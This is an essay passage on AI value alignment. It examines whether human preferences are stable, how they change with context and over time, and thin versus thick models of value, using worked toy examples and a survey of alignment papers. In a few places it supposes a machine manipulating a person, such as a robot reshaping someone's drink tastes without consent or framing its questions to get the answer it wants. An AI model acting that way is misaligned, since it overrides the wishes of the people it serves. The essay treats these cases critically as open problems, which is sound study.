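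Srivastava and Schrater also prove that this person is indistinguishable from someone with a fixed utility function if three conditions hold: she ranks any two options the same way in every context that contains both, her rankings are transitive across contexts, and she has encountered each option in a pair without the other equally often.

The last condition is easy to break. Suppose a woman has found tea acceptable 55% of the time and coffee 45% when both were available. Her office offers only coffee and water, and there she has found coffee acceptable 90% of the time. If the office context has half the weight of the other, coffee's desirability is (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9)/1.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.55 for tea. She therefore picks coffee over tea, although tea was acceptable more often when she could have either. Laboratory experiments usually show every participant all the options equally often,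 so they tend to satisfy this condition. Srivastava and Schrater suggest that this is why economists so often find stable preferences.

The diner's switch from salmon to steak is weaker evidence against stored values than it appears, because a change in her beliefs can explain it without any change in her wants. For example, she might always value a good steak at 1, a burnt one at 0 and salmon at 0.6. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the chef can cook steak, she orders salmon. If the frog legs raise her estimate to 80%, she orders steak. An experiment by Vlaev and colleagues, which Srivastava and Schrater cite, is stronger evidence. People paid much more to avoid a medium electric shock when the other shocks on offer were milder than when they were stronger. The bets are even harder to explain by a change of belief, because participants knew all the odds and payoffs from the start.

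The model has limits, most of which Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge. It assumes that people judge probabilities accurately, which they do not, and it leaves out the effects of delay. Taken literally, it requires someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time to consult 1,999 memories. Srivastava and Schrater also assume the preferences in each context and show that the known effects follow, which is better evidence that people could manage without stored values than that they do.

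### A want that the machine can change

Even a preference that is settled today may not last. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several ways preferences change. People adapt to what is available to them, learn what they enjoy, reflect, and sometimes change their preferences on purpose, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better.

Some of these cases are easy to fit to a fixed θ. If a person is only finding out what she likes, θ can stay the same while her knowledge of it improves, and a machine can aim at what she would want if she knew more. This does not work when her wants change in a way that is neither a discovery nor a correction, and the problem is worse when the machine can cause the change.

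Suppose a robot will serve someone one drink a day for 90 days. Today she values coffee at 2 and tea at 1. If the robot serves her tea for 30 days, she will then value tea at 3 and coffee at 0.

- By the tastes she has today, 90 coffees are worth 180 and 90 teas are worth 90, so the robot should serve coffee.
- By the tastes she has on each day, the coffees are worth 180 and the teas 30 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 210, so it should serve tea.
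- By the tastes she ends up with, whichever drink the robot served was the right one.

Even if the robot knows every number here, it may still not know what to do, because adding up the wants of a person's successive selves requires a weight for each self, and the robot cannot learn those weights by observing her. Serving only her current tastes does not avoid the problem, since the robot might then find it worthwhile to change them. It needs a way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. Micah Carroll and co-authors took up this problem in 2024, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll also co-wrote, cites their work for the point that it is not obvious where to draw the line.

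### The reasons behind a ranking

A further objection, made in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that a preference is a "thin" concept, which ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct preferences from reasons and from richer evaluative concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, and a utility function at best summarises the result.

Two shoppers both tell an assistant "no dairy". One cannot digest lactose and the other objects to how farmers treat cows. Their rankings agree on every product they have bought so far. Then the shop starts stocking lactose-free cow's milk, which suits only the first shopper. A learner whose reward functions have only one feature for dairy cannot tell the two shoppers apart, even though either could have explained the difference in a sentence.

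*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that context, and then acts on the resulting ranking. The woman with two job offers might judge them by salary, distance from her parents and how interesting the work is. If she cannot trade these off, the second stage leaves a gap in the ranking, so the model allows for the incomplete preferences discussed earlier. Evaluating an option by a single value can also be complex. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what other people already know, and judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do.

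*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related complaint but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that most of what people value has a rational structure from which others can predict it. For example, we can predict that the French president's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom without ever having observed him. The value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the value of the difference it makes to the chances of other things they value. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If she does not value being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccination is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to her. If she moves somewhere with almost no flu, its value falls to almost nothing. A learner that has only recorded +15 for "vaccinated" will keep booking her vaccinations after she moves, and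 will not infer that she would like to avoid flu in other ways.

This is a fair criticism of a reward function that rewards vaccination directly. It is less fair to IRL in general, because a learner whose states include flu can give flu the negative reward and use the transition function to explain the vaccination. That learner would also need to know what Miriam believes about vaccines. If her belief is false, the designer has to decide whether the machine should serve the want she has or the one she would have if better informed. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open.

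His argument does not support the view that there is no true θ. He treats values as psychological facts, and defines a person's value for an outcome as the judgement she would make if she encountered it, even if she has never thought about it. By this definition, a value can exist before anyone asks about it. But the definition gives a single number only if her judgement does not depend on how she encounters the outcome, and her judgement of the long shot does depend on that.

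Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction or correct them for bias, but only if they already have a view about which influences distort a choice.

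Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without ranking the values themselves. A model might:

- admit only criteria that are part of living well, which excludes "acquiring wealth" if wealth is merely a means
- require a link to real practices, such as a norm that a community actually accepts
- test whether a consideration stays useful from many points of view, as honesty tends to
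- admit a new value only if it improves on an old one, as when respect for the listener explains when to put honesty before tact and when not to

In one method of this kind, a language model interviews people about a hard case and records what they attend to when choosing. Someone who starts with a political slogan may end by naming compassion. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

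They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. A grammar for values restricts the candidates, and a designer has to choose it before the interviews begin. They also argue that nobody can elicit preferences well without a theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about and an interviewer needs some way to choose the informative ones. Their proposal therefore gives Θ a better structure but still requires it.

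### What alignment papers take values to be

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far research on aligning AI with human values relies on these thin assumptions. They took four highly cited papers, collected 576 that cited them, and kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered questions about it. The table gives some of the counts and how often the annotators agreed.

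| What the paper does | Share of the 94 | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The counts at the top of the table are fairly reliable, but the count for static values is not, because annotators agreed on it only half the time. That is little better than chance, given how common each answer was. Smart and colleagues report the low agreement figures and say they do not claim to have built an objective survey.

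The choice of starting papers also favours this result. All four are about training AI systems on human feedback, mainly people's comparisons between outputs, so papers citing them are likely to use preferences and maximise a reward. A sample that started from work on moral philosophy or robots might look different.

Smart and colleagues go further and say that anyone who adopts the preference optimisation framework is committed to the belief that values are individual, static and a matter of maximising utility. That does not follow, since an engineer can use a reward function as a device without holding that belief. Still, if 79% of papers do not describe what they mean by values, readers cannot tell which authors hold the belief and which are only using the device.

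### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

The best-known defence of settled wants is "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" ("there is no disputing about tastes"), a 1977 article by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices, income or skill before supposing that tastes have changed. On their account, someone who listens to more and more music has learned how to listen, so she gets more enjoyment from each hour, though she cares about musical enjoyment no more than before.

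The same treatment works for the robot and the drinks. Suppose θ assigns 1 to each unit of enjoyment, and the state records how many cups of tea she has had. At first a tea gives 1 unit and a coffee gives 2, but after 30 teas, a tea gives 3 and a coffee gives 0. One unchanging reward function now covers all 90 days, so the robot no longer has to choose which θ to serve.

The question disappears because the designer has answered it. On this description the teas are worth 210 and the coffees 180, so the robot should spend a month changing her, whether or not she would agree to it today. That may be right for music lessons, but it sounds wrong for a drink she did not ask for, and worse for a drug. A description in terms of stable tastes can fit both welcome and unwelcome changes, so it can't distinguish them.

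The state can also include context. The diner's reward function can give one number to "salmon when there are no frog legs" and another to "salmon when there are", much as a history could record the alternative drink in the earlier example. For the two bets, the state would record whether somebody had asked her to choose between them or price them. The resulting function correctly describes the person and predicts her answers. But a robot buying her a betting ticket still has to decide which of the two states reveals the bet she would be better off with. If the robot also chooses how to ask her, it can get whichever answer suits it.

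A more modest defence is that a reward function can be a good approximation for a limited task even if it is a poor theory of the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this. When buying groceries, planning a journey or checking homework, people usually know how they want to trade quality against price or time against comfort. If the machine cannot act outside the task, a badly learned reward can also do only limited damage.

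The experiments on reversals are consistent with this. Lichtenstein and Slovic built their pairs so that both bets would pay nearly the same on average, and Srivastava and Schrater note that very strong preferences do not normally reverse. Anyone offered a sure $4 or a sure $16 would choose the $16, however the question was asked. So a learner could treat θ as precise where the options differ a lot and as blurred where they are close. The blur may be wide, though, because the two bets' average payoffs differ by only a cent, while people typically overpriced long shots by several dollars.

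### What a larger set would repair

Many of these criticisms apply only to a narrow Θ. A designer can separate the two shoppers who avoid dairy by adding features for lactose and for cows. She can represent Miriam's reasons by including flu in the state, and the tea drinker's habits by including past cups. Thick models give the candidates a different form, but a designer could in principle include them in a hypothesis space too. The difficulty is then choosing a rich enough set and finding enough data to learn from it, as in the example of drinks that depend on the last three drinks.

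For prediction, changing tastes are a problem only for narrow sets, since a larger set can include every θ the person might come to have. But any fixed set runs into trouble when the machine must choose which θ to serve. The robot in the example had all the candidates it needed and still faced that choice.

The same is true of preference reversals, if constructivists are right about them. When the state includes the question, a broad enough Θ can predict both answers. But if the person had no preference between the bets until somebody asked, no candidate describes a preference she already had, however many are added. A defender of stored preferences can still hold that she had one and that the questions distort it. The dispute matters little for a choice between a sure $16 and a sure $4, but it matters a good deal for close choices that a machine might make on someone's behalf without asking.

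Incommensurable values are a problem for any set of ordinary reward functions, however large. A designer could replace each function's single number with a list of numbers, one for each value, and leave some pairs of options unranked. The machine would need a rule for what to do when its options are unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* bases its rule on what people expect of a good assistant, who would make sure that the woman with two job offers had the facts she needed and would not pretend to know which job was better. She could endorse that rule, but it describes how to help her, so it isn't a candidate for what she wants.
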